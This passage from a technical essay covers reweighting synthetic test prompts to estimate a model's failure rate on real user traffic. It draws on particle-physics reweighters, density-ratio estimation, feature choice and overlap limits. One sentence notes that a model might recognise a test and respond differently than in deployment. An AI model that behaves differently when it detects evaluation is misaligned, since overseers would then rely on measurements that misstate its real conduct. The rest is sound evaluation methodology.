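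|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector hits (binned) | 0.2478 | 0.0098 | 0.0180 | 0.0075 |
| Muon track quality (binned) | 0.0956 | 0.0042 | 0.0128 | 0.0043 |
| B meson momentum | 0.1093 | 0.1126 | 0.0044 | 0.0047 |
| Lower muon transverse momentum | 0.0623 | 0.0604 | 0.0017 | 0.0036 |
| B meson decay vertex quality | 0.0094 | 0.0175 | 0.0490 | 0.0021 |
| B meson decay time | 0.0037 | 0.0060 | 0.0324 | 0.0044 |

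The reweighter reduced the mismatch on the worst variable from 0.248 to 0.0075, and no other variable ended above that. The ordinary classifier did slightly better on two variables but made two others much worse. For example, decay time had matched well before reweighting, at 0.0037. The classifier raised its mismatch to 0.0324, while the reweighter raised it only to 0.0044.

The comparison is encouraging, but Rogozhnikov reports neither the sample sizes nor how the classifier was tuned, so a better classifier might have closed much of the gap. Rogozhnikov also says the reweighter needs less data to reach the same quality, but gives no figures. Matching each variable separately does not guarantee that their combinations match, so Rogozhnikov also trained a classifier to check the combinations.

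### Settings and extreme weights

An evaluator has to choose how closely the weights fit the training prompts. A closer fit removes more of the mismatch but produces more extreme weights, some of which reflect only chance.

The table compares the defaults of hep_ml, Rogozhnikov's software package, with the settings in three physics studies, including a later ATLAS search, *Search for pair production of higgsinos in events with two Higgs bosons* (2024). Both ATLAS searches looked for hypothetical particles called higgsinos and reweighted a common type of recorded collision to predict the background in a rarer type.

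| | hep_ml defaults | ATLAS 2019 | ATLAS 2024 | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | – | 27 | 51 | 6 to 12 |
| Trees | 40 | 100 | 50 to 100 | 100 |
| Maximum depth | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Minimum leaf size | 200 | 250 | 250 | 30 |
| Learning rate | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | not given |

**Depth** limits the number of successive splits in a tree. A depth of 3 allows up to 8 leaves, and a depth of 5 up to 32. If every tree had a depth of 1, the final weight would be the product of a factor for length, a factor for topic, and so on, with no adjustment specific to long health prompts. Deeper trees can make that adjustment, but they leave fewer prompts in each leaf.

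**Minimum leaf size** limits the noise in each leaf's ratio. In a pool of 10,000 synthetic and 2,000 deployment prompts, a leaf of 200 would contain about 33 deployment prompts if it had the same mix as the pool. Chance alone would make its ratio uncertain by about 19%, compared with about 49% for a leaf of 30. Lin and colleagues could allow leaves that small because they had millions of simulated events.

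A related setting, regularisation, adds a constant $k$ to both totals in a leaf, so the log ratio becomes $\log\big((w_{\text{dep}} + k)/(w_{\text{syn}} + k)\big)$. Without the constant, and with samples of equal size, a leaf with 198 deployment prompts and 2 synthetic ones would multiply the weights of those two by 99. hep_ml's default of $k = 5$ reduces the multiplier to 29, before the learning rate shrinks it further. The constant also stops a leaf without deployment prompts from setting weights to exactly zero, which no later tree could undo.

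**The number of trees** matters because the multipliers compound. If each of 40 trees raises a prompt's weight by 10%, the final weight is about 45 times the original. Once the trees have corrected the real differences, further trees fit chance differences. To avoid this, mcreweight can stop training when the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance on held-out data no longer improves. The 2024 ATLAS search used 50 trees for its 2016 data and 100 for 2018, when it had more data.

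**The learning rate** sets how much each tree changes the weights. A lower rate gives more stable weights but needs more trees. Both ATLAS searches also trained each tree on a random part of the data, 70% in 2019 and 40% in 2024, which makes it harder for successive trees to fit the same chance differences.

mcreweight can search for good settings automatically. It keeps the ones that leave a newly trained classifier least able to distinguish the weighted simulation from real data. An evaluator who tunes the weights this way needs separate data for the final check, because the search has already selected for a good result.

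The algorithm gives both samples the same total weight during training, so unequal sample sizes need no separate correction. The output weights may not average 1, and the hep_ml source code does not normalize them, but users can do so by dividing by the mean.

### Folds and bootstrap repeats

As with an ordinary classifier, each synthetic prompt's weight should come from a reweighter that was not trained on that prompt. hep_ml has a folding option for this, which assigns examples to folds individually and at random. That suits independent collisions, but if the prompts include near-copies, the evaluator should assign folds by scenario instead.

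Folding doesn't show how much the weights would change with a different sample of prompts. The 2024 ATLAS search estimated this kind of variation with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples. It trained 100 extra reweighters on the same events, each time giving every event a random whole-number weight that averaged 1, so some events dropped out and others counted two or three times. The background estimate was the median over all 101 reweighters, and half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles was the statistical uncertainty from reweighting.

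An evaluator could calculate the weighted failure rate with 101 reweighters in the same way. If the median were 3.8% and the two percentiles 3.2% and 4.6%, the uncertainty from the weights would be half the gap between the percentiles, or 0.7 percentage points. The evaluator would also need to add the uncertainty from the limited number of observed failures, much as ATLAS added the uncertainty from the size of the sample it reweighted. All prompts from the same user should get the same random weight, or the spread will probably be too small. The bootstrap cannot reveal an error that all 101 reweighters share, such as one caused by leaving out an important feature.

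### Matching one neutrino simulation to another

Lin and colleagues applied the reweighter to simulations for MINERvA, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab. The experiment had a large set of collisions simulated with an old version of a physics program, and they wanted these to match the output of a newer version without repeating the computationally intensive simulation of the detector. They generated four million events with each version.

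They divided the events into seven categories by the number of detectable protons and neutrons, then trained a separate reweighter for each category. The features were the momenta and energies of the particles the detector could measure. A separate constant corrected the total size of each category. The usual 100 shallow trees failed in one category, which instead needed 20 trees up to 30 levels deep.

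On held-out events, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances fell for the variables used in training. They also fell for variables not used in training, such as the proton's angle and the imbalance between the proton's and muon's momenta. Those variables follow from momenta that the trees did use, so checking them tested whether the weights had captured combinations of features, which they largely had.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues gave the reweighter less information. When they trained a single reweighter on the muon's momentum alone, the momentum imbalance did not visibly improve. It improved as they added the protons' total energy and separate categories, and improved most when they added the leading proton's momentum. None of these reduced versions did as well as the full design. Weights based only on prompt length and topic could likewise fail to correct for how much detail users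 put in their requests.

The reweighting also produced extreme weights. The old program often generated protons with exactly zero energy, an artefact mostly removed in the new version, and the trees gave many of these events a weight of zero. If a prompt generator adds a stock phrase that users never write, otherwise useful prompts could be removed in the same way. The researchers also discarded events with weights above 100, which they found only in rare regions. Lowering this limit to 10, 5 or even 3 made no visible difference to the combined distributions. The limit may matter more when estimating a failure rate, because a few rare prompts can account for many of the failures.

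Lin and colleagues warn that reweighting may not preserve correlations with variables the reweighter wasn't trained on. They also excluded one kind of event from the new simulation because the old one could not produce it, which ensured overlap but narrowed the target. An evaluator who excluded some deployment traffic for the same reason would be estimating the failure rate only for the traffic that remained.

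### A neural network for a similar task

Physicists also use neural networks for reweighting. The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *Reweighting simulated events using machine-learning techniques in the CMS experiment*, trained a neural network to distinguish two simulations and used its odds as weights. One part of the network processes each particle separately and a second part processes the sum of the results, so it can handle a varying number of particles.

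In one test, CMS changed a setting that controls radiation in collisions that produce top quarks. CMS trained and validated the network on 80 million events, and the weights it assigned to events all lay between 0.8 and 1.2. The reweighted simulation agreed with the target to within 1% to 2%. CMS repeated the training 50 times on random selections of events, and the results varied by less than 0.5% to about 2%, depending on the momentum.

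A second test matched a simpler physics calculation to a more exact one. Reweighting with bins in two variables left gaps of up to 6% in the top quark's momentum, which was not one of those variables. The network reduced these gaps to within statistical uncertainty. But the number of particle jets still did not match, because the network's inputs described only the top quarks, not the additional radiation.

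These results do not show that networks are better than boosted trees, since CMS did not run the tree method on the same tasks. Synthetic prompts are likely to be a harder case, because an evaluator may have thousands of prompts rather than millions, and the weights can differ widely. Even in the simple two-topic example, they were 0.375 and 3.5.

### Which features suit trees

Boosted trees suit tables with up to a few dozen columns, such as prompt length, topic, language and the number of earlier turns. They handle numbers and yes-or-no properties together and need no assumption about the shape of the relationship. The ATLAS searches used 27 and 51 variables. For the smaller set, the researchers repeatedly added the most useful variable until the match stopped improving. For the larger set, they relied on the trees to select variables.

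Trees are less suitable for raw text, which first has to be converted to numbers. An embedding represents a prompt as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, each of which usually means little alone. A difference between users' prompts and synthetic ones may depend on many of these numbers together, and a tree that splits on one number at a time needs many splits to approximate it.

A long list of features also makes a tree more likely to split on a chance difference between the sources. If there were 1,000 prompts from each source, no real difference between the sources, and 1,000 unrelated features that each divided the prompts in half, the best split would typically have a chi-squared of about 11. That is enough to produce multipliers of roughly 0.86 and 1.16. Evaluators can reduce this risk by condensing each embedding into a topic label or a few summary numbers before fitting the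 trees. They can also use the full embedding in a regularised logistic regression, which combines all the numbers at once.

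## Turning prompts into features, and what the features must capture

Physicists record a collision as a short list of numbers, but a prompt is a string of text. Seegmiller and Preum point out that text has no explicit feature space, so any comparison of two sets of prompts has to rely on proxy features. The evaluator chooses these features, and the weights then match the synthetic set to deployment traffic on them. Other properties of the prompts match only to the extent that they vary with the chosen features.

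*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) proves that features preserve the density ratio exactly if the original can be reconstructed from them. But the ratio for whole prompts is nearly impossible to estimate, because hardly any prompt occurs twice. Usable features therefore discard most of the prompt, which does no harm as long as the discarded part doesn't affect the failure rate.

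### When weights on features give the right failure rate

So far $x$ has stood for a prompt and for its features alike, but the two now need separate symbols. Write $z$ for the features of prompt $x$, and $w(z) = p_{\text{dep}}(z)/p_{\text{syn}}(z)$ for the weight. The average failure rates among prompts with features $z$ are

$$m_{\text{dep}}(z) = \sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x \mid z)\, f(x), \qquad m_{\text{syn}}(z) = \sum_x p_{\text{syn}}(x \mid z)\, f(x).$$

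With perfect weights and unlimited data, the weighted failure rate is

$$R_w = \sum_z p_{\text{syn}}(z)\, w(z)\, m_{\text{syn}}(z) = \sum_z p_{\text{dep}}(z)\, m_{\text{syn}}(z),$$

because multiplying $p_{\text{syn}}(z)$ by the weight gives $p_{\text{dep}}(z)$. The true rate is the same sum with $m_{\text{dep}}(z)$ in place of $m_{\text{syn}}(z)$, so the error is

$$R_w - R = \sum_z p_{\text{dep}}(z)\,\big[m_{\text{syn}}(z) - m_{\text{dep}}(z)\big].$$

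The estimate is right if prompts with the same features have the same average failure rate in both sources. It could also be right if differences in opposite directions cancel out, but an evaluator has no reason to count on that.

A stricter condition is that prompts with the same features have the same distribution in both sources, or $p_{\text{dep}}(x \mid z) = p_{\text{syn}}(x \mid z)$. This guarantees equal failure rates but is stronger than the estimate needs. For example, users might type their health questions in lower case while the generator capitalises properly. The two sets of health prompts then have different distributions, but the weighted failure rate is still correct if capitalisation doesn't affect the model's responses.

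The weaker condition has to hold separately for each kind of failure and each model. For example, spelling mistakes may not affect whether a model claims to have run code, but could lead it to confuse two drug names. Weights that work for the first failure could then be wrong for the second. If the stricter condition held, the same weights would work for every failure and every model. Both conditions assume that the model responds to the same text in the same way in a test and in deployment, which may not be true if it recognises the test.

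### A difference that topic labels miss

Suppose a synthetic set has the same mix of topics as deployment traffic, but within every topic, 20% of deployment prompts contain a false premise, compared with 2% of synthetic ones. (A question about which vitamin cures type 1 diabetes fastest falsely assumes that one of them does.) Suppose also that the model fails on 10% of prompts with a false premise and on 1% of the others.

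The true failure rate is 20% of 10% plus 80% of 1%, or 2.8%. The topics already match, so every topic weight is 1 and the weighted estimate is 2% of 10% plus 98% of 1%, or 1.18%.

For a single missing yes-or-no property like this one, the error is the product of two differences:

$$R_w - R = (0.02 - 0.20) \times (0.10 - 0.01) = -0.0162.$$

The harm from leaving a property out of the features depends on how much its frequency differs between the synthetic prompts and deployment traffic, and on how much it changes the failure rate. If either difference is zero, leaving the property out does no harm.

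Adding a feature for whether a prompt has a false premise corrects the estimate. Prompts with a false premise then get a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and the others get a weight of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. In a set of 1,000 synthetic prompts, these weights lower the effective sample size to about 377.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false premises, and that the result depended on how strongly the question expressed the premise. A yes-or-no label for false premises may therefore be too coarse.

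The frequency of false premises also differs between test sets and real use, though usually in the opposite direction from the example. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from WildChat and found false premises in about 13%. Earlier collections of natural questions had 21% to 25%, and some synthetic benchmarks contain only questions with false premises. Wang and colleagues then used the two-group calculation above to reweight real benchmark scores to the 13% share. With these weights, simply asking the model to answer did better than every method designed to catch false premises, because those methods also rejected many true ones. The 13% estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues warn that the share may be higher in fields such as medicine and law.

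### What different kinds of features keep and lose

| Features | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Length, language, number of turns | Basic form, measured almost without error | What the prompt is about |
| Topic labels | Subject matter | How the user asks, and how hard the request is |
| Attributes graded by a model | Any property the evaluator can describe | Properties nobody thought of, and accuracy where the grader errs |
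| Word or n-gram counts | Vocabulary and short phrases | Meaning that depends on longer context |
| Embeddings | Much of the meaning, including unexpected differences | A clear account of what the weights correct |
| Likelihoods under two language models | Word order and style, in one number | The reason for a difference, and stable weights for long prompts |

Length, language and number of turns are sensible features to start with because a program can measure them the same way in both sources. Topic labels correct the largest differences in subject matter, but they would not have removed most of the error in the Warsaw study.

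**Attributes graded by a model** can describe what makes a prompt difficult. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge each question required. They added a measure of how hard the answer was to guess, then used the 19 numbers to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. On kinds of tasks absent from training, the predictions had an average AUC (here, the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure) of 0.81. A language model fine-tuned on the question text reached 0.79, and averaged GloVe vectors, an old type of word embedding, reached 0.74. On entirely new benchmarks, the AUC for the graded scales fell to 0.75, and the AUCs for the other two methods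 fell by more. These results concern correct answers, so the same scales may be less useful for predicting failures such as flattery.

The grader's mistakes matter most when the attribute is rare in the synthetic set. If a grader catches 80% of false premises and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts, weights based on its labels would give a failure rate of 1.97% in the example above. That is only about half of the correction needed, because a large share of the flagged synthetic prompts would have no false premise. Real graders can be much worse. In one test by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash with web search recognised 94% of false premises but rejected 24% of true ones. With those error rates, the estimate would rise only from 1.18% to 1.26%. An evaluator should check the grader against human labels in both sources before using its output for weights.

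**Word counts** have a history in choosing training data. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, wanted to pick documents from a huge collection so that the selection resembled a smaller target set. They listed each document's words and pairs of adjacent words, and used a hash function to assign every item to one of 10,000 buckets. If $\gamma_{\text{target}}[j]$ and $\gamma_{\text{raw}}[j]$ are the shares of items in bucket $j$ in the two collections, and $n_j$ is the document's count in that bucket, its weight is

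$$w = \prod_j \left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{target}}[j]}{\gamma_{\text{raw}}[j]}\right)^{n_j}.$$

Xie and colleagues then sampled documents in proportion to the weights. Models trained further on the selected text averaged 83.8 across eight tasks, compared with 82.6 for random selection. Across eight selection methods, a closer match in word counts correlated with better results, at 0.82. They acknowledge that these features capture only superficial overlap in wording. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) also uses these features to select training data.

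The formula suits evaluation less well, because it treats every word and word pair as independent evidence and multiplies their factors together. A seven-word prompt has 13 features (seven words and six adjacent pairs). If each is 10% more common in deployment traffic, the prompt's weight is about 3.5. For a 100-word prompt, with 199 features, it would be about 170 million. Logistic regression on the same counts can learn smaller factors for words that occur together, so it is a safer choice for estimating a failure rate from a few thousand prompts.

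**Likelihoods under two language models** extend the same idea to whole sentences. The evaluator trains one model on deployment prompts and another on synthetic ones. The difference between the log probabilities they assign to a prompt estimates its log density ratio. Xie and colleagues describe an older version, Moore-Lewis selection, which keeps the documents with the largest differences. Small errors add up here too, so if the estimated difference is off by 0.2 per token, the weight of a 50-token prompt is off by a factor of about 22,000. Dividing the difference by the number of tokens gives a classifier a more stable feature, but it still measures how much a prompt resembles each source, which may have little to do with failure.

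**Embeddings** can pick up differences that nobody listed in advance. Seegmiller and Preum prefer embedding-based measures of change because future prompts may differ from past ones in unforeseen ways. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) used embeddings to reweight evaluation results, but to correct for a change in the model's answers rather than in the prompts. They used human judgements of older models' answers to estimate how often people would prefer a newer model's answers to its competitors'. They chose weights that brought the embeddings of the judged examples as close as possible to those of the new ones, and used those weights to correct predictions from judge models.

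Their guarantee requires the judge's error to depend only on the text's embedding and to vary smoothly with it. This is a version of the feature condition, applied to the judge's error instead of the failure rate. The requirement is hard to verify. In one experiment with 1,600 human judgements, weighting alone missed the true preference rate by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 7 for the combined method.

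A richer embedding was not consistently better, either. When Xiang and colleagues replaced theirs with weighted counts of words and word pairs, the error fell in three of four comparisons but rose from 2.9 to 11.4 percentage points in the fourth. Large embeddings make overlap harder and require more data. One term in Xiang and colleagues' error guarantee shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of judged examples and $d$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. With ten directions, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many examples.

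### Mandoline: weights from hand-written properties

The most detailed work on choosing features for a weighted evaluation is Mandoline, which Chen and colleagues built for image and text classifiers before today's chatbots existed. Its users write short rules, called slicing functions, that mark whether each example has some property. For example, a rule might look for the word "not" to find negated sentences.

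Chen and colleagues divide the properties of the data into four groups:

- properties that affect performance, differ between the sources, and have a rule
- properties that affect performance and differ between the sources, but that the user missed
- properties that differ between the sources but don't affect performance
- properties that do not differ between the sources

They prove that weights based on the first two groups give the right answer, so the evaluator can ignore the rest. In the false-premise example, the premise belongs to the second group until somebody writes a rule for it.

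The weighting step works on the rules' outputs alone. With $g_i = 1$ if an example has property $i$ and $-1$ if it does not, the weights take the form

$$w(g) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\, g_i + \sum_{(i,j)} \delta_{ij}\, g_i\, g_j\Big),$$

where the second sum covers pairs of rules that the user believes to be related. Mandoline picks the $\delta$ values that bring the weighted source data as close as possible to the target data. At the best values, every property has the same share in both, as in raking, and so does every listed pair. Users can also state how often each rule is wrong, and the method adjusts for it. This is one possible remedy for an unreliable grader, provided the user knows its error rates.

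Chen and colleagues bound the total error by a sum of three terms. One comes from wrong beliefs about how accurate the rules are. Another is sampling error, which grows with the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples. The remaining term comes from the missed properties $h$:

$$\sum_g p_{\text{dep}}(g) \sum_h \big|\,p_{\text{dep}}(h \mid g) - p_{\text{syn}}(h \mid g)\,\big|.$$

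Collecting more data does not reduce this term. In the false-premise example it equals 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36, so the bound allows an error of up to 36 percentage points, while the actual error is 1.62 percentage points. The bound assumes that the missed property affects failures as much as possible, so it is useful for understanding the sources of error but far too loose to use as an error bar.

The experiments compared estimated accuracy with the true accuracy on the target data. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

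| Change from source to target | No weights | Classifier weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces: blurry share rises from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments: different mix of groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs: one genre to many | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

In the first two tests, the researchers created the difference between the collections themselves, so they knew which properties had changed. Even so, the ordinary classifier did better on the comments. The third test is closer to an evaluator's situation because nobody knew exactly how the two collections differed. In that test, the rules used the tested model's own predictions and its uncertainty about them. An evaluator could do the same with a language model, which would require running it on the deployment sample but not scoring its answers.

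Another experiment shows that leaving out a relevant property can cause a large error. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the target contained only pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. Matching on a rule that detected this overlap still left an error of 16.9 percentage points. Among overlapping pairs, the second sentence failed to follow in 1.7% of the original source data but 50% of the target data, and matching on overlap alone did not correct this difference. Adding rough rules for negation, sentence structure and model uncertainty lowered the error to 5.9 points. Adding the output of a classifier trained to tell the sources apart lowered it to 0.6. The classifier helped partly because the researchers had put 1% of the target collection into the source data, which gave it relevant examples to find.

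### Deployment weights when scoring is expensive

Zhang and colleagues start from a short list of features too, but assume the list is sufficient. Their deployment-weighted score requires outcomes to have the same distribution in the benchmark and in deployment once the features are fixed, which implies the feature condition derived above. They also assume that the density ratio is bounded and known, so their theory leaves out the error from estimating it with a classifier.

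Their contribution is a way to score fewer answers. Suppose an expert scores a random part of the synthetic set and a cheap judge model scores all of it. Let $\bar{Y}$ be the weighted average of the expert scores, and $\bar{S}_{\text{part}}$ and $\bar{S}_{\text{all}}$ the weighted averages of the judge's scores on the part and on the whole set. The estimate is

$$\bar{Y} - \beta\,\big(\bar{S}_{\text{part}} - \bar{S}_{\text{all}}\big).$$

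If the random part contains unusually easy prompts, the judge's average there will differ from its average on the whole set, and the second term corrects for that. Any bias in the judge's scores largely cancels because it affects both averages. In theory, with a large sample and the best $\beta$, the variance is multiplied by $1 - (1-\pi)R^2$, where $\pi$ is the share of prompts the expert scores and $R^2$ measures how well the judge's scores explain the expert's after weighting. If the expert scores 20% of the prompts and $R^2$ is 0.5, the variance falls by 40%.

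Zhang and colleagues allow the features to be a hash bucket or a low-dimensional summary of an embedding, as long as the evaluator fixes them in advance. Their theory does not cover weighting on a full embedding.

### Choosing features

A classifier trained to tell the sources apart relies most on the features that differ most between them, which may have no effect on failures. Suppose that 95% of synthetic prompts in the false-premise example end with a punctuation mark, compared with 40% of users' prompts, and that punctuation has no effect on the model. Punctuation alone separates the sources with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for false premises. But leaving out false premises hides more than half of the failures, while leaving out punctuation causes no error.

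Including punctuation would also give each of the 5% of synthetic prompts without a final mark a weight of 12, which would cut the effective sample size of 1,000 prompts to about 136 with no gain in accuracy. Chen and colleagues showed a more extreme case with simulated data, adding a meaningless feature that was present in every target example and rare in the source. As the feature became rarer in the source, the error of classifier-based weights grew until it exceeded the difference the weights were meant to correct. Mandoline had no rule for the feature, and its error stayed at 0.01.

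An evaluator can therefore start from what predicts failure:

1. Define the failure precisely. Read transcripts in which it occurred and list the properties of the prompt that could have contributed.
2. Test which properties predict failure, using results from an earlier model or from a part of the synthetic set that the final estimate won't use.
3. Measure the remaining properties in both sources with the same program or grader, without telling a grader which source a prompt came from.
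4. Keep the properties whose frequency differs between the sources, either overall or within a topic.
5. Fix the list before calculating the weighted failure rate, so that the result can't influence the choice.
6. Afterwards, repeat the calculation with each feature left out in turn. A large change shows which features the estimate depends on and whose measurement deserves a second look.

The second step is difficult when failures are rare. In the example, a synthetic set of 1,000 prompts would contain 20 with false premises, and about two of those would produce failures. Chance would produce a result like that about 2% of the time, so testing 50 candidate properties would yield about one such result even if none of them mattered. Writing additional pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the false premise would measure the effect with far less data. An evaluator should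 also keep a property when there is a strong reason to include it, even if the test is inconclusive.

A classifier that separates the sources can still help find candidate features. The evaluator can train one on embeddings, read the prompts it classifies most confidently, and ask whether the differences could plausibly change how often the model fails. Missing punctuation is unlikely to matter, but several questions from users who had misread a medical leaflet could probably change the failure rate.

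## Overlap: when the synthetic set lacks the right prompts

The overlap condition, that every kind of deployment prompt can occur in the synthetic set, is

$$p_{\text{syn}}(z) > 0 \quad\text{whenever}\quad p_{\text{dep}}(z) > 0,$$

where $z$ again stands for a prompt's features. If users send some combination of features that the generator never produces, the density ratio there is infinite, and there is no synthetic prompt to carry the weight. If the generator produces it very rarely, overlap holds on paper, but a handful of prompts decide the result.

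### Absent prompts and rare prompts

Suppose a kind of prompt makes up a share $m$ of deployment traffic and is absent from the synthetic set. The weighted average then estimates $R_{\text{cov}}$, the failure rate on the traffic that the set does cover, while the true rate is

$$R = (1-m)\,R_{\text{cov}} + m\,R_{\text{miss}}.$$

In the Warsaw study, questions about the academic calendar were missing from the synthetic set, and $m$ was 7.5%. The failure rate on everything else was 3.8%, so the true overall rate could be anything from 3.5%, if the model never fails on calendar questions, to 11.0%, if it always does. More questions from the same generator would not narrow this range.

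Such a gap doesn't show up in the weights and barely shows up in the classifier's AUC. If the other 92.5% of traffic matched the synthetic set perfectly, all the weights would be equal and the best possible AUC would be only 0.54. To find the gap, the evaluator has to read the deployment prompts that the classifier scores close to 1.

Replaying real conversations can also leave gaps. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but their forecasts do not cover conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process.

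Prompts that are common in deployment but rare in the synthetic set make the estimate noisy. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 10% of deployment traffic but only 3 of 1,000 synthetic prompts. Each of the three gets a weight of about 33, so a single failure among them raises the estimated failure rate by 3.3 percentage points. If the model passes all three, its failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 63% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Adding 97 more prompts of this kind would reduce each one's weight to about 1.1, and one failure would then raise the estimate by only 0.1 points.

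In a finite set, an evaluator often can't tell the two problems apart. A kind of prompt that the generator produces once in 10,000 attempts will be missing from 37% of sets of 10,000 prompts.

### How quickly the effective sample size falls

A simple case shows how much separation reweighting can tolerate. Suppose one feature follows a bell curve with variance 1 in both sources, and the two means are a distance $d$ apart. Measured from the synthetic mean, the correct weight is

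$$w(z) = e^{\,dz - d^2/2}.$$

These weights average 1 over the synthetic set, and their squares average $e^{d^2}$, so the effective sample size is $e^{-d^2}$ times the actual one. The difference between a random deployment value and a random synthetic one has mean $d$ and variance 2, so the best possible AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

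| Distance $d$ | Best AUC | Effective size of 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 7,790 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 3,680 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 183 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1 |

If the first classifier easily separates synthetic from deployment prompts, reweighting will probably work badly. At an AUC of 0.98, 10,000 reweighted synthetic prompts provide about as much information as one deployment prompt. With a distance of 3 between the two curves, about a fifth of deployment traffic typically lies beyond the most extreme of the 10,000 synthetic prompts, even though the curves formally overlap everywhere.

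The exact figures depend on the shape of the distributions. Suppose no user would send 9,000 of the 10,000 prompts in a synthetic set, and the other 1,000 match deployment traffic perfectly. The AUC is 0.95, but the effective sample size is 1,000, compared with 45 for bell curves with the same AUC. The evaluator should therefore check whether a high AUC comes from deployment prompts that the synthetic set lacks or from synthetic prompts that users never send.

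There is also a limit that applies to any shape. If overlap holds and the AUC is at least two thirds, the effective sample size under the correct weights satisfies

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \le 2.25\,(1-\text{AUC}).$$

The upper limit on the effective sample size comes from the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that average 1 and produce the given AUC. At an AUC of 0.95, the effective sample size is at most 11% of the number of prompts in the sample.

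### The density chasm

The table assumes that the evaluator knows the correct weights. When the sources are far apart, a classifier also has trouble estimating them. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, called this the density-chasm problem. They measured distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over deployment prompts:

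$$\text{KL} = \sum_z p_{\text{dep}}(z)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(z)}{p_{\text{syn}}(z)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in nats. For the two bell curves it equals $d^2/2$, or 4.5 nats at a distance of 3. Rhodes and colleagues found that classifiers typically estimated ratios accurately when the divergence was below about 20 nats, but were often severely wrong above that. At 20 nats, a typical deployment prompt is almost 500 million times as common in deployment traffic as in the synthetic set. Raw text can easily reach this level, since a difference of 0.2 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 100-token prompt.

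The estimates fail because a classifier can separate distant sources almost perfectly without getting the ratio right. Choi and colleagues give an example where the two sources are bell curves centred at $m$ and $-m$, and the correct logistic regression has a slope of $2m$. If every sampled example from one source is positive and every one from the other is negative, a steeper slope always lowers the training loss, so the fitted slope grows without limit. The slope stays finite only if some examples fall on the other source's side of zero, and the number of samples needed to find any grows exponentially with $m^2$.

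Rhodes and colleagues showed the same problem with one very narrow bell curve and one broad one. Their classifier had the correct form and a single parameter, which they fitted by grid search. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far off, and exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly. The divergence in this example works out to about 13 nats, so 20 nats is not a safe limit.

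Their repair, telescoping, builds a chain of intermediate datasets between the sources, trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the ratios:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_m} = \frac{p_0}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_m}.$$

If two bell curves were 6 standard deviations apart, for instance, telescoping could place eleven evenly spaced curves between them. This would turn one comparison with an AUC of nearly 1 into twelve, each with an AUC of 0.64. In experiments, telescoping accurately estimated divergences above 30 nats. Choi and colleagues instead trained a neural network to map both sources into a shared feature space without losing information, and estimated the ratio there.

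In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) later found problems with both repairs. When they tested telescoping on two well-separated bell curves, each classifier in the chain was accurate on its own training data but not on samples from the two original sources, where the final ratio has to be right. They also pointed out that a reversible mapping can't bring two distributions any closer, and found that Choi and colleagues' method did not work well on their problems. They instead trained one classifier to distinguish both sources and several intermediate sets, and took the difference between its scores for the two sources as the log ratio. This was often much more accurate than telescoping.

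*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) follows a continuous path between the sources instead of a fixed number of steps. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) warns that its own estimator may be inaccurate when the sources overlap little, and recommends plotting the estimated log ratios for both samples to check for extreme values. In *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) studied a related quantity, the average log ratio. They proved that its uncertainty from a finite sample grows with the divergence between the two distributions, even when both are known exactly. Intermediate distributions help in training but do not remove this limit.

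The repairs also don't make a weighted failure rate usable, because weighting fails at smaller gaps than the ones they address. At 4.5 nats, well before the chasm, even perfect weights leave 10,000 prompts with an effective size of about 1. With a better estimate of the ratio, the evaluator can measure more accurately how far apart the sources are, but this doesn't add any prompts.

### How far simulated users are from real ones

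Several studies from 2026 measured this distance for simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 language-model simulators. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. On an index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for different groups of people.

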